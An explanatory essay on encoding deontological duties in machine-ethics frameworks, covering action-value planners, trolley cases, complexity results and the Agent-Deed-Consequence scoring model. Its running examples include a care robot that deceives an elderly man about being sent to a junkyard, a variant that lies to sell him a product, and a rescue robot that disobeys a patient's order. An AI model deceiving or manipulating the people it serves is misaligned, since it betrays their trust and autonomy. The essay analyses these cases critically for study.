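# Representing deontological duties in machine ethics frameworks

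## Duties, intentions and what a machine has to be told

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral standards into machines, so that a robot or program can tell permissible acts from forbidden ones. Anderson and Anderson (2007) wanted machines to behave acceptably toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines, and argued in *Machine Ethics* that this requires machines to represent ethical principles explicitly. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) describes the field's practice as formalising an ethical theory until engineers can implement it.

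Deontology (from the Greek *deon*, duty) is the family of moral theories on which duty requires some acts and forbids others, regardless of how much total good they would produce. Duties are easy to state but awkward to represent in a machine. "Do not lie" might become a number attached to the act of lying, a rule that blocks it, a penalty during training, or a ban on acting for certain purposes, and a machine may behave differently under each. The most compact scheme gives every action a single positive or negative value for the intention behind it. It is far from obvious that one value can capture duty-based reasoning, and judging this first requires some philosophy and a concrete case.

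### Mr Smith's robot

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library for checking a robot's actions against several moral principles. It describes a care robot that works in the home of an elderly man, Mr Smith. The robot's task is to get him to exercise and eat well, but he is not interested. So the robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. Nobody plans to send it there, but Mr Smith believes the story, does his daily exercises and gets healthier.

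Wächter and Lindner put a fuller version to thirty students, using a humanoid robot head that an experimenter secretly operated. In their version, the care robot is called Jonas and Mr Smith has a weak heart, and they state outright that the lie would misuse his trust. Sixteen participants wanted Jonas to lie and fourteen did not. Participants cited the lie's usefulness nine times and called it a white lie six times, but some objected that lying is bad in itself, that it would betray Mr Smith's trust, or that he alone is responsible for his health. Thirty students are weak evidence about people in general, but the near-even split suggests that the case has no obvious answer, which makes it a fair test for a machine.

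### Duty against outcome

Consequentialists judge a choice by the state of affairs it brings about. Utilitarians, the best-known group among them, measure that state of affairs by happiness or welfare. The idea suits a computer well, because it can give each outcome a utility (a number for how good it is), add up the utilities, and pick the action with the highest total. If the benefit to Mr Smith's health outweighs the harm of his false belief, the robot should lie.

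The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses a case called Transplant to illustrate the standard problem with judging acts only by their outcomes. Five of a surgeon's patients will each die without a new organ, and a sixth, healthy patient could supply all five organs. If nothing else is at stake, adding up the outcomes requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, but deontologists forbid it. A duty can rule out the act that would do the most good, and an encoding that lets enough good outweigh any prohibition fails to capture this.

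Deontologists disagree about how much good is enough to justify breaking a prohibition. Absolutists say no amount is. Threshold deontologists let a prohibition give way once the consequences become dire. For example, they might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand. They have struggled to explain why the threshold should be a thousand rather than nine hundred. Philosophers can leave the threshold vague, but a programmer who wants to use one has to specify a value.

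In *The Right and the Good*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) supposes that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 for someone to whom no promise was made. Ross thought that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise. He observed that a person who keeps a promise thinks more of the past than of the future, and that his whole reason is usually that he promised. A prediction of what will happen next does not include that reason. Ross also doubted that anyone could measure good so exactly, though he was willing to assume that it comes in definite amounts.

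A machine that counts broken duties as bad outcomes, even with a large negative number attached, is still maximising. Some consequentialists take a similar approach, treating respected rights and kept duties as part of the good to maximise. If a broken promise is simply a bad event, the agent should break one promise whenever doing so prevents two other people from breaking theirs. Most deontologists reject that conclusion because they think a duty governs each agent's own conduct. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one patient even to stop two colleagues from doing the same. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. A parent's obligations to her own child, which a stranger does not share, are a milder example.

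Critics find this concern with keeping one's own hands clean unattractive, and their complaint raises a real puzzle. If violations are bad, why wouldn't fewer of them be better? The entry on deontology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the puzzle as unsolved. The practical consequence for a designer is still fairly clear. The program has to record *whose* lie it is, because a count of the lies told in Mr Smith's house would not distinguish the robot's own deception from a neighbour's.

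Many of the strictest duties are prohibitions. On one common view, holding a baby's head under water breaks a categorical duty because it is killing, but walking past a baby who lies face down in a puddle does not, because it is failing to save. Many people find this difference far too small to matter so much. A robot with only prohibitions can satisfy all of them by standing still. Other duties require action. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a robot whose only rule is to fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger, so it breaks the rule by doing nothing.

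The firefighting rule is also conditional, since it does not apply to a burning room with nobody in danger. Such duties are common. Repaying a loan, for example, is a duty only for someone who has borrowed. A fixed value attached to the action "hand over fifty euros" cannot express this duty, because the same payment may be a repayment, a gift or a bribe. The program needs the duty, the condition under which it applies, and a way to find out whether that condition holds.

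Designers also have to decide how many kinds of verdict a system should be able to give. Deontologists usually leave room for acts that are permissible but not required, including generous acts beyond the call of duty. A simple maximising consequentialist leaves little room for such acts, since on that view anything short of the best available act is wrong. A programmer therefore cannot tell from a plus sign beside an action whether the agent must do it or whether doing it would merely be good.

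### Strict, wide and prima facie duties

Immanuel Kant divided duties by how much choice they leave the agent. As the Kant Lexicon's *Perfect duties* explains, a strict or "perfect" duty requires a particular act or omission, such as keeping a promise or repaying a debt. A wide or "imperfect" duty requires the agent to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, but lets the agent choose when and how to serve it. Breaking a strict duty is culpable. Passing up one chance to help someone is a shortfall but not culpable, though a policy of never helping anyone would be.

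A machine that judges one action at a time can detect a breach of a strict duty, but neglect of a wide duty shows only over many actions. A checker without memory could therefore approve each refusal to help without detecting a policy of refusing. Kant placed honesty among the strict duties and beneficence among the wide ones, so the lying robot breaches a strict duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* explains that he reached such results by testing whether the agent's maxim, its reason for acting in the form "I will do this action for this purpose", could be a universal law.

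Ross thought Kant too rigid here. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. Ross's explanation, which has remained influential, is that the person has two *prima facie* duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that the duty to relieve distress is weightier in this situation. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Even an overridden duty still matters, so the person who breaks the promise rightly feels some compunction and owes the friend some amends. A program that stores only its final verdict keeps no record of the overridden duty, and so has no basis for apologising later.

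Ross drew up a provisional list of the sources of such duties: one's own promises and past wrongs, services received from others, the just distribution of happiness, the chance to improve other people's lot or oneself, and, more stringent than beneficence, the duty not to injure others. The duty not to lie falls under promises. To enter a conversation, he suggested, is to give an implicit undertaking to speak truthfully. If a talking robot can give such an undertaking, which is not a small "if", then Mr Smith's robot has a duty of honesty on one side and a duty of beneficence on the other. Ross offered no formula for deciding between them. He thought that a person studies the situation and arrives at an opinion, never a certainty. (He also used "conditional duty" as another name for a prima facie duty, which invites confusion with duties like the borrower's. Nobody has a duty to repay a loan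 before taking one, whereas an outweighed promise was binding all along.)

### Goal, means and side effect

The duties discussed so far concern what an agent does, but some duties seem to concern what it is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts two pilots whose bombs will kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber targets civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber targets a military site and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Many people judge only the tactical bomber's act permissible.

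A goal is an outcome for whose sake the agent acts. A means is something the agent brings about to reach the goal. A side effect is an outcome the agent foresees but does not aim at as either a goal or a means. The civilian deaths are a means for the terror bomber but a side effect for the tactical bomber.

The principle of double effect turns this into a test. In its traditional form, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act itself is good or at least morally neutral, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one. An unintended harm can still be wrong under this principle. A doctor who gave a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones could not defend it by pointing out that the death was a side effect. Some harms that serve as a means are permissible,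 as when surgeons amputate limbs to save lives.

In the story of Mr Smith, his health is the goal and his false belief is a means to it. "Goal" here can simply mean the outcome for which the robot's planning software selected the action, and it need not imply an inner life. If Mr Smith also lies awake worrying about the robot, his distress may be part of the means rather than a side effect, since the lie works only because he cares what happens to the robot. Philosophers call the difficulty of separating the two the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution.

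An engineer who labels results "intended" or "not intended" by hand may also be recording a moral verdict. Joshua Knobe's experiments, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect, found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto one workman to save five others seems merely to foresee his death. If the aim were instead to spare a rare wildflower, the same person might seem to intend the death, even though the causes and effects are arranged the same way.

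Deontologists disagree about whether the wrongness of an act depends on the agent's intentions. Ross held that duty concerns acts and never motives, so a person can be obliged to repay a debt, but not to repay it from a sense of duty. Other theorists place the wrong in the intention, which makes the duty "do not intend death" rather than "do not cause death". Others require both the act and the intention, which makes it "do not kill in carrying out an intention to kill". A machine's duties can therefore leave out intentions and still be deontological, though leaving them out may be a mistake.

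### What goes in and what comes out

A machine-ethics framework takes a description of a situation, the agent's options, and some moral information, and returns a verdict on each option. The system that Lindner and colleagues built takes a model of the situation and an ethical principle. It judges whether the action is permissible and records which conditions of the principle the action meets and which it violates. Bentzen laid the groundwork for this in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), where he reduced the question of whether double effect permits an action to whether a certain logical formula is true.

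None of this requires the machine to be a moral agent in any deep sense. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that "machine ethics" is a single consistent idea, since weak versions hardly amount to having an ethics and strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. The doubt is reasonable, but it is less of a problem for a program that sorts options into permissible and impermissible while its users remain responsible.

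The moral information is the harder problem, because somebody has to supply it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that there is no widely accepted ethical theory to build in, and that the common technique of training an agent with numerical rewards for outcomes tends to favour consequentialism from the start. Lindner and colleagues respond to the lack of an agreed theory by giving the robot several principles, so that it can signal uncertainty or ask a human when the principles conflict. Each principle can still use only the information included in the description of the situation.

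In a variant of the Mr Smith case, the robot tells him in the same words that it faces the junkyard if it cannot motivate him, but it does so to sell him an exercise bike from the robot's manufacturer. If he doesn't use the bike, he is poorer and no fitter, and a program that compares outcomes can distinguish this lie from the original one. But even if he rides it every day, gets his money's worth, and ends up just as healthy as in the original case, his health is now a side effect of the sale rather than the goal of the lie.

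The sales version still looks worse. The two lies break the same implicit promise and do much the same good, so Ross would have to locate the difference in the robot's motive. Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, holds that deceiving a patient should always serve the patient's best interests, increase his autonomy, lead to no harm and be transparent. Those conditions count against a lie told for the maker's profit, but they also count against the original lie, which stops working once Mr Smith sees through it. A value attached to the act of lying is the same in both cases, and a tally of the results is nearly the same. To tell the two lies apart, a program must therefore store something about an action beyond its name and its effects.

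## Giving each action one moral value

The simplest way to put duties into a machine is to give every action a number and forbid the actions whose number is negative. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) develops this approach for automated planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions from a starting situation to a goal. The number, called an action value, belongs to the act itself and does not depend on its consequences. Because actions with the same name get the same value, this method cannot distinguish between Mr Smith's two lies. It still captures a good part of what deontologists want and takes very little computation.

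### A number for every act and every fact

In this kind of planning, a situation is a list of facts, such as the position of a lever or whether a man is alive. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which change some of the facts. Events outside the agent's control, such as a tram rolling forward, also change facts at set times. A function *u* assigns a real number to every fact and to each of the agent's actions. Negative numbers mark a fact or action as morally bad, zero as neutral, and positive numbers as good.

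The deontological principle takes one line. A plan consisting of the actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ is permissible if and only if

*u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The deontological principle does not use the values of facts. The utilitarian principle adds up the values of all the facts that hold when a plan ends, and the plan is permissible only if no situation the agent could have reached has a higher total.

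The one-line rule has some properties that deontologists would recognise. Nothing can offset a negative value, so a plan with nine good actions and one bad action fails however well it turns out. Only the agent's own actions have action values, and other people's lies count as events in the model, so a robot may not tell one lie to stop two neighbours from lying. An action's value also need not match the values of its effects, which means a modeller can mark lying as bad even if every effect of a particular lie is good. Lindner and colleagues deliberately allow this because deontologists hold that acts can be good or bad in themselves, but a modeller can require the values to be consistent where that seems desirable.

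The deontological rule uses only the sign of an action's value. A value of −0.01 blocks an action as firmly as −1,000 does, and a value of 7 has the same effect as 0. The values range over all real numbers because the utilitarian principle needs degrees of good and bad. The resulting deontology is absolutist, and a threshold deontologist has no way to specify a threshold. The rule also doesn't make an action with a positive value a duty, or even preferable to a neutral one.

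### The lever and the footbridge

Lindner and colleagues tried the principle on two standard cases. In both, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can pull a lever that sends the tram onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. Many people would pull the lever but not push the man.

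In both models, the survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5, while the survival of the one is worth 1 and his death −1. The goal is for the five to live. Pulling the lever has a value of 0, and pushing the man has a value of −1.

| Plan | Action value | Total at the end | Deontological verdict | Utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | permissible | permissible |
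| Leave the lever alone | none below 0 | 1 − 5 = −4 | permissible | impermissible |
| Push the man | −1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | impermissible | permissible |
| Do not push | none below 0 | 1 − 5 = −4 | permissible | impermissible |

The utilitarian principle cannot distinguish the two cases because the totals are the same. The deontological principle distinguishes them as many people's intuitions do, but only because the modellers assumed that pushing is inherently bad, with a value of −1, and that pulling is neutral. Someone who thinks that steering a tram into a man is killing him could enter −1 for pulling as well, and the same rule would then forbid it. The match with intuition is therefore no evidence that the principle is a good one, since the modellers put that intuition into the model when they chose the values.

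### Deleting the forbidden actions

A designer can use the rule to produce plans as well as to check them. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) removed every bad action from the planner's list before planning began. Any plan the planner then finds is permissible, and if it finds none, no permissible plan reaches the goal.

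*Bounded Morality* (2026) treats rule-based ethics in much the same way. It assigns minus infinity to any course of action that breaks a rule, and the agent picks the best of the rest. Ruling out options early can greatly reduce the search, but in extreme cases no option remains. If each action has a single value and "do nothing" is neutral, the agent always has a permissible option, but it may be of no use. If every route to the goal contains a bad action, the planner cannot prefer the least bad one.

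The rule also produces short explanations. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a similar care robot, which can either beg an old man called Frank to exercise or lie to him about its own fate, as Mr Smith's robot did. Begging is neutral and lying is bad, so every plan that includes the lie is impermissible. When a supervisor asks the system to compare the two plans, its explanation is that the plan with the lie is impermissible because "lying to Frank is bad", whereas begging him is not.

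That account accurately describes how the program reached its verdict, but it explains little about why Frank should not hear the lie. If the supervisor asks what is wrong with lying to Frank, the program can give only a negative number, with no mention of his trust or of an implicit promise to speak truthfully. The 2022 paper by Krarup and colleagues reports a user study in which such explanations helped people understand the principle behind a robot's plan. That understanding is useful, but it does not show that the entries are right.

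### Why the check is so cheap

To check a plan against the deontological principle, a computer looks up each action's moral value in turn and stops if it finds a negative number. A plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The task can therefore be done in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists usually treat such problems as manageable.

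The utilitarian principle is far harder to check, because the program has to establish that the agent could not have reached a better outcome. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow 2³⁰ (more than a billion) situations, and the program must work out which of them the agent could have brought about. Lindner and colleagues proved that this task is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The "complete" problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast (polynomial-time) method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method.

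The proof takes any planning puzzle and adds two new facts worth 1 each, with everything else worth 0. One new action makes the first fact true straight away. Another makes the second fact true, but the agent can perform it only after solving the original puzzle. A plan that performs only the first action ends with a total of 1, and the agent could have reached 2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Judging a plan with one trivial step can therefore require solving an arbitrary planning puzzle.

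Checking whether a plan satisfies the principle of double effect is co-NP-complete, so it also has no known polynomial-time method. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof can consist of a harm and a set of places in the plan where deleting it makes the goal fail, which shows that the harm was a means. A "yes" requires that no such combination exists, and each extra effect in the plan doubles the number of combinations to rule out.

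The main computational difficulty is searching through alternative plans, whether a program follows duties or weighs outcomes. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) reports that comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time in its system, while deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A utilitarian program that only had to total the results of one plan would also be quick. A deontological robot that has to find a permissible plan, and not just check one, still faces an ordinary planning problem after deleting its bad actions, and such problems are generally PSPACE-complete.

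A program that uses *u* needs little computation partly because the modeller has already made the moral judgements. Kant tested an agent's reason for acting, and Ross studied the situation and weighed the duties in it. The program does neither and just looks up the value that the modeller assigned to each action.

### Good, neutral or bad

If the rule uses only the sign of an action's value, a designer doesn't need numbers. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2016) label each decision good, neutral, bad or undetermined. Good and neutral decisions are acceptable, and bad ones are unacceptable. They label decisions instead of actions so that "do nothing" can have its own label, which is neutral. Their deontological verdicts on the lever and footbridge dilemmas match those in the table above.

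The "undetermined" label improves on a bare number, because a zero may mean either that an act is morally harmless or that nobody has thought about it. However, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier's revised account in *Embedded ethics* (2018) kept only good, neutral and bad as labels for decisions, so a designer who is unsure about an act still has to pick one of them.

The revised account includes a harder case, in which a military drone is sent to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, but then the civilians are harmed. The researchers label both decisions good, so the deontological test accepts both.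 Once they rank human lives above goods, their utilitarian test accepts only the sacrifice of the drone.

It may be right to count both options as acceptable, since deontologists do not claim that duty always requires one particular act. But the labels cannot show whether the drone has two conflicting duties or just two acceptable options. Assigning a larger positive number to protecting civilians would not help, because the rule treats all values of zero or more the same.

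Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective. They ask why killing should count as bad, and they do not explain how their function assigns the labels. They also note that people would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945. Their deontological formula cannot represent this difference, although they consider it important. The function that assigns labels takes only the decision as input. The deontological judgement function, like their other judgement functions, also takes the initial situation, but it ignores it. They remark in the 2016 paper that the initial state does not matter in this framework.

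### Duties that one value cannot express

The function *u* has the same gap. In the planning model, an action's physical effects can depend on the situation. For example, pulling the lever moves it left if it was on the right, and right if it was on the left. But *u* gives each action the same moral value in every situation, so pulling is worth 0 whether the side track holds nobody, one person or fifty people.

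If each action has only one moral value, the framework cannot represent conditional duties. When handing over fifty euros has a value of zero or more, the robot is allowed to pay a bribe, and when the value is negative, it is forbidden to repay a loan. A high positive value still would not oblige it to repay, because the rule does not penalise omitting a good action.

This is part of a more general problem with duties to act. A permissible plan contains no bad actions, so it remains permissible if some or all of its actions are removed. Doing nothing is therefore always permissible, and no assignment of values to a robot's possible actions can make any of them obligatory, including saving a drowning man.

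A modeller might try to fix this by making idleness bad, giving the value −1 to the planning model's "empty action", which has no preconditions and no effects. But the model pads out short plans with empty actions until the last scheduled event has happened. In the lever case, the tram keeps moving after the bystander has acted, so even the plan to pull the lever contains empty actions. If the check includes the padding, both the bystander who pulls the lever and the one who watches fail. If it ignores the padding, the bystander who watches passes, because their plan has no other actions.

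In Krarup and colleagues' 2022 version of the trolley problem, a separate action called "refrain" has a value of 0, so refraining and pulling the lever are both permissible. Changing that value to −1 would force the agent to pull the lever, but it would also make refraining wrong when the tracks are empty.

Lindner and colleagues include a principle against idleness, which they take from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. A plan fails if it ends in a harm that some other plan would have prevented. This principle is based on the values of facts rather than actions. Checking it is PSPACE-complete, and it leaves no permissible plan in either trolley case, because the agent could have prevented whichever harm occurs by choosing differently. To detect an omission, a program has to consider what the agent could have done instead, and an action's value contains no information about that.

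Combinations of actions cause a different difficulty. Imagine that the robot has promised Mr Smith to leave either the front door or the back door unlocked at night, so that he can always get out. Locking the front door alone is fine, so its value must be at least zero. Locking the back door alone is fine too, so the same goes for that. But then a plan that locks both doors contains no bad action and passes, although it breaks the promise. Making one of the two actions negative would block the plan, at the price of forbidding something harmless. No pair of numbers gives the right verdict in all three cases. (A number for a whole history of actions might do better, but that is a different proposal.)

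This is an awkward result for a paper whose stated aim is to judge whole plans. The paper points out that a utilitarian who judged one step at a time would reject every temporary loss, even one that led to a much greater gain. Its utilitarian principle avoids this by judging a plan by its final state. Under its deontological principle, however, a plan passes exactly when each of its actions would have passed alone.

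Finally, an act done for two different purposes gets the same verdict, as with Mr Smith's two lies. A strict Kantian would accept that both lies are forbidden, but the problem is more troubling for neutral acts. Begging Frank to go for a walk is permissible whether the robot's goal is to make him fitter or to get him out of the house so that a burglar can enter. The theft does not count against the plan because it is the burglar's act, not the robot's. The deontological rule does not use the robot's goal, even though the planner has a record of it.

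### Splitting one act into many

One possible fix is to split broad actions such as "lie" or "pay" into narrower ones, each with its own moral value. The modeller could list "pay fifty euros to a creditor" and "pay fifty euros to an official as a bribe" as separate actions.

Splitting actions by circumstance solves more than one might expect. "Lock the back door while the front door is locked" can have the value −1, which protects the promise to Mr Smith. "Stand still while a man drowns who could be saved" can also have a negative value, provided the program checks idle moments like any other action. But to know whether the robot could save the man, the program has to search for a plan that would do it, so the check is no longer quick.

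Splitting actions by purpose makes the list grow quickly. Suppose a lie has ten foreseeable outcomes and the robot may or may not aim at each of them. That gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one lie, including the version that aims at none of them. Five yes-or-no circumstances would multiply this by 32, giving 32,768 versions. Recording whether each outcome is a goal, a means or a side effect would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions before considering any circumstances. Many of these combinations would make sense, though some would not.

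A computer can easily store a table of that size, but a person has to supply the moral judgements, and nobody is going to make thousands of them for every action a robot can perform. A sensible modeller would instead write a general rule, such as "every version that aims at giving someone a false belief is bad". If the false belief is one of the ten outcomes, this rule settles 512 of the 1,024 entries. But then the rule expresses the duty, and the numbers in the table merely follow from it.

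Including the purpose in an action's label also leaves a loophole. Suppose the modeller gives "lie for his health" the value 0 and "lie to sell him a bike" the value −1. The robot says the same words in either case, so the two actions have the same preconditions and effects. A planner whose goal is to sell the bike no longer has the second action on its list, but it can use the first instead, because the label "for his health" doesn't make health the robot's goal.

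Lindner's later work avoids this by having a program work out the descriptions. *Permissibility-under-a-Description Reasoning for Deontological Robots* (2020) starts from the idea, familiar in the philosophy of action, that an agent always acts under some description. The accompanying software, documented in *Terminological reasoning about actions in action plans*, represents each action in a plan by its name, the circumstances, the facts it causes and the agent's reasons for performing it. The modeller defines types of action, such as "Kill" for anything that causes a death and "Rescue" for anything that causes someone's survival. The program then lists every type that fits each action, so it classifies pulling the lever as a rescue, a killing and a mere pull.

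The program describes whole plans as well as single actions. If an agent flips a light switch twice, the first flip turns the light on and the second turns it off, but the plan as a whole causes nothing. Similarly, a modeller could define "locking Mr Smith in" as a type that fits the plan to lock both doors but not the locking of either door alone.

These descriptions let a designer attach values much more flexibly, but the designer must again decide what to do when one act is both good and bad. If a single bad type is enough to forbid an act, pulling the lever becomes impermissible because it is a killing, which reverses the verdict of the 2019 model. If a good type can excuse a bad one, pushing the man off the footbridge becomes permissible, since that also kills one person and rescues five. To separate the two cases again, the designer needs a type that records whether the death serves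 the rescue. The verdict would then depend on the stored causes and reasons, and the number would only label the result.

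## Scoring intention, duty and outcome separately

A designer can also give one action several scores. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues score the agent, the act and its results separately. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson score each action on several prima facie duties. In both systems the robot has to choose one action, so the program must combine the scores. Combining them can erase a distinction that the separate scores preserve.

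### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model began as an account of how people make quick moral judgements. According to *Deciphering moral intuition* (2018), people evaluate three components of a situation. The Agent component covers a person's intentions and character, which virtue ethicists emphasise. The Deed component covers what the person does, which deontologists emphasise, and the Consequence component covers the resulting harms and gains, which consequentialists emphasise.

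Pflanzer and colleagues turned this into a formula for robots in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* (2022):

M = (A × WA) + (D × WD) + (C × WC)

A, D and C are scores from 1 to 5 that the AI gives to the three components of a plan. WA, WD and WC are weights that a programmer or user chooses, and they add up to 1. M is the plan's overall moral value. The formula only evaluates plans, so other software has to generate them.

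In the example, part of a building has collapsed, and a rescue robot finds a conscious person with a trapped leg and an unconscious person with a head wound. Two more people lie deeper in the rubble, but the robot doesn't know that. The table gives M with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, then with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| What the robot does | A | D | C | M (outcome weight 0.4) | M (outcome weight 0.6) |
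|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputates without consent, then takes both people out | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Amputates with consent, then obeys an order to take both people out | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Amputates with consent, disobeys the order, and saves all four | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

The last plan scores highest under both sets of weights, but it gets its 5 for outcome only because the scorers know about the two hidden survivors. Pflanzer and colleagues accept that a robot choosing in advance would have to use predicted consequences.

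The deed scores are harder to defend. Amputating without consent and amputating with consent both get a 4. Pflanzer and colleagues justify the score for the non-consensual amputation by its efficiency in saving both people, and they mark down the consensual one because nobody else was saved. Those reasons concern results, which the formula already counts under C. Obeying or disobeying the patient's order looks like a question of duty, yet it affects only the Agent score. Pflanzer and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary examples, so little should be concluded from them, but scoring duty separately is of little use if the duty scores are based on results.

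Shussett and Dubljević (2025), in *Applying the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) Model to Smart City Ethics*, use a scale with more deontological labels. A score of +2 means supererogatory (good beyond the call of duty), +1 obligatory, 0 indifferent, −1 potentially excusable and −2 forbidden. Unlike a fixed action value, the scores can depend on who is acting. Trying to stop a terrorist attack scores +1 for a police officer, whose job it is, and +2 for a civilian.

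They then use deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, to turn the total into a verdict. At +4 or above, the system infers an obligation to bring the situation about, and at −4 or below it infers an obligation to prevent it. Totals in between go to a human. A dedicated officer (+1) who tries to stop an attack (+1) and succeeds (+2) totals +4, just enough for an obligation to bring the situation about. A decorated officer (+1) who chases a shoplifter (+1) and causes a bystander's death (−2) totals 0, so the system infers neither obligation.

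These cut-offs are very cautious. Three scores with five possible values each make 125 combinations, and 105 of them go to a human. A deed with a negative score can never be automatically obligatory, because even with the best aim and outcome the total is at most 3. However, a deed that scores −2, the value for "forbidden", is not automatically prohibited when the aim and outcome are neutral. Shussett and Dubljević intend this because they think acting on such a case would be too paternalistic, but a deontologist would want to know what "forbidden" means if that score alone does not trigger a prohibition.

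The cut-offs also assume an unweighted total, which can range from −6 to +6. But Shussett and Dubljević repeat the 2022 formula, and if its weights still add up to 1, the total must fall between −2 and +2. No situation would then reach a cut-off, so a programmer would have to rescale either the cut-offs or the total. Testing may reveal problems like this. In NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically*, Shussett described simulations across several technologies as the next step.

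### The nurse's lie

An earlier news release from NC State gives the example of a nurse who lies to a patient making obnoxious demands so that she can treat another patient in more urgent need. It suggests that most people would find this acceptable. The release gives no scores, but reasonable ones on the 2025 scale would be +1 for the nurse's aim, −1 for the lie and +2 for the outcome. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the total is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.8, a positive score consistent with the judgment the release attributes to most people.

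Suppose instead that she tells the same lie to slip out for a cigarette, but happens to find the urgent patient on the way and treats him. The deed and the outcome are unchanged, but her aim now scores −1, and the total falls to 0.2. Similarly, Mr Smith's robot can get different Agent scores for lying for the sake of his health and lying to sell him an exercise bike, even if he ends up equally healthy. Separate scores have a clear advantage over a single action value here, because they distinguish these cases without requiring the modeller to split one lie into many separate actions.

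The verdict depends heavily on the weights. If the deed counts for 0.8 and the other two components for 0.1 each, the nurse's original lie totals −0.5 and becomes unacceptable. When the aim and outcome have equal weights, her lie passes if the deed's weight is below 0.6 and fails if it is above. The formula provides no basis for choosing a weight on either side of 0.6.

### When a good outcome cancels a breach

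The nurse's good outcome outweighs her breach of honesty, as most people seem to think it should. But the same arithmetic applies to a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to supply organs for five others. If his aim scores +1, the killing −2 and the outcome +2, the weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.5, so the killing counts as acceptable. The ADC formula takes intention into account, but it drops the simpler rule that rejects any action with a negative value, which would have blocked the killing.

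A designer could give the deed more weight. With 0.55 for the deed and 0.225 for each of the others, the surgeon's total falls to −0.425, while the nurse's stays just positive at 0.125. Once the deed has more than half the weight, no combination of aim and outcome can make up for a deed that scores −2.

The same weights also let a very good deed outweigh both a bad intention and a bad outcome. A civilian who disarms a terrorist (+2) in order to keep the bomb for his own use (−2), after which it kills many people (−2), gets a total of 1.1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.2, which is positive. A weighted sum treats good and bad deeds symmetrically, but deontological prohibitions are one-sided. Killing a patient is enough to make a surgeon's act impermissible, but being heroic in one respect isn't enough to make an act permissible.

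It would work better to check the deed first, reject anything that scores −2, and apply the formula to the rest. Pflanzer and colleagues' verbal description of the ADC model is stricter still, with a negative judgement if any component is negative. This differs from their formula, because the nurse would be judged negatively for a lie that scores only −1.

### What people's judgements can show

Shussett and Dubljević propose starting with provisional weights and updating them with surveys of the population. Whether that would work depends on how stable people's judgements are and what the surveys measure.

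*Morality on the road* (2025), by Pflanzer and colleagues, describes an experiment on everyday driving. They recruited philosophers with at least a master's degree and analysed 274 responses, after excluding 32 people who gave the same answer throughout. In one story, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident, which gives eight versions. A second story, about a man driving his mother's cat to the vet, also had eight. Each participant read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

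All three components affected the ratings. Across both stories, obeying or breaking the traffic rule accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings, the driver's character for 5% and the outcome for 4%. These effects came largely from the school story, where character accounted for 15%, obeying or breaking the rule for 12% and the outcome for 4%. When the researchers analysed the cat story separately, they found no significant differences between its versions.

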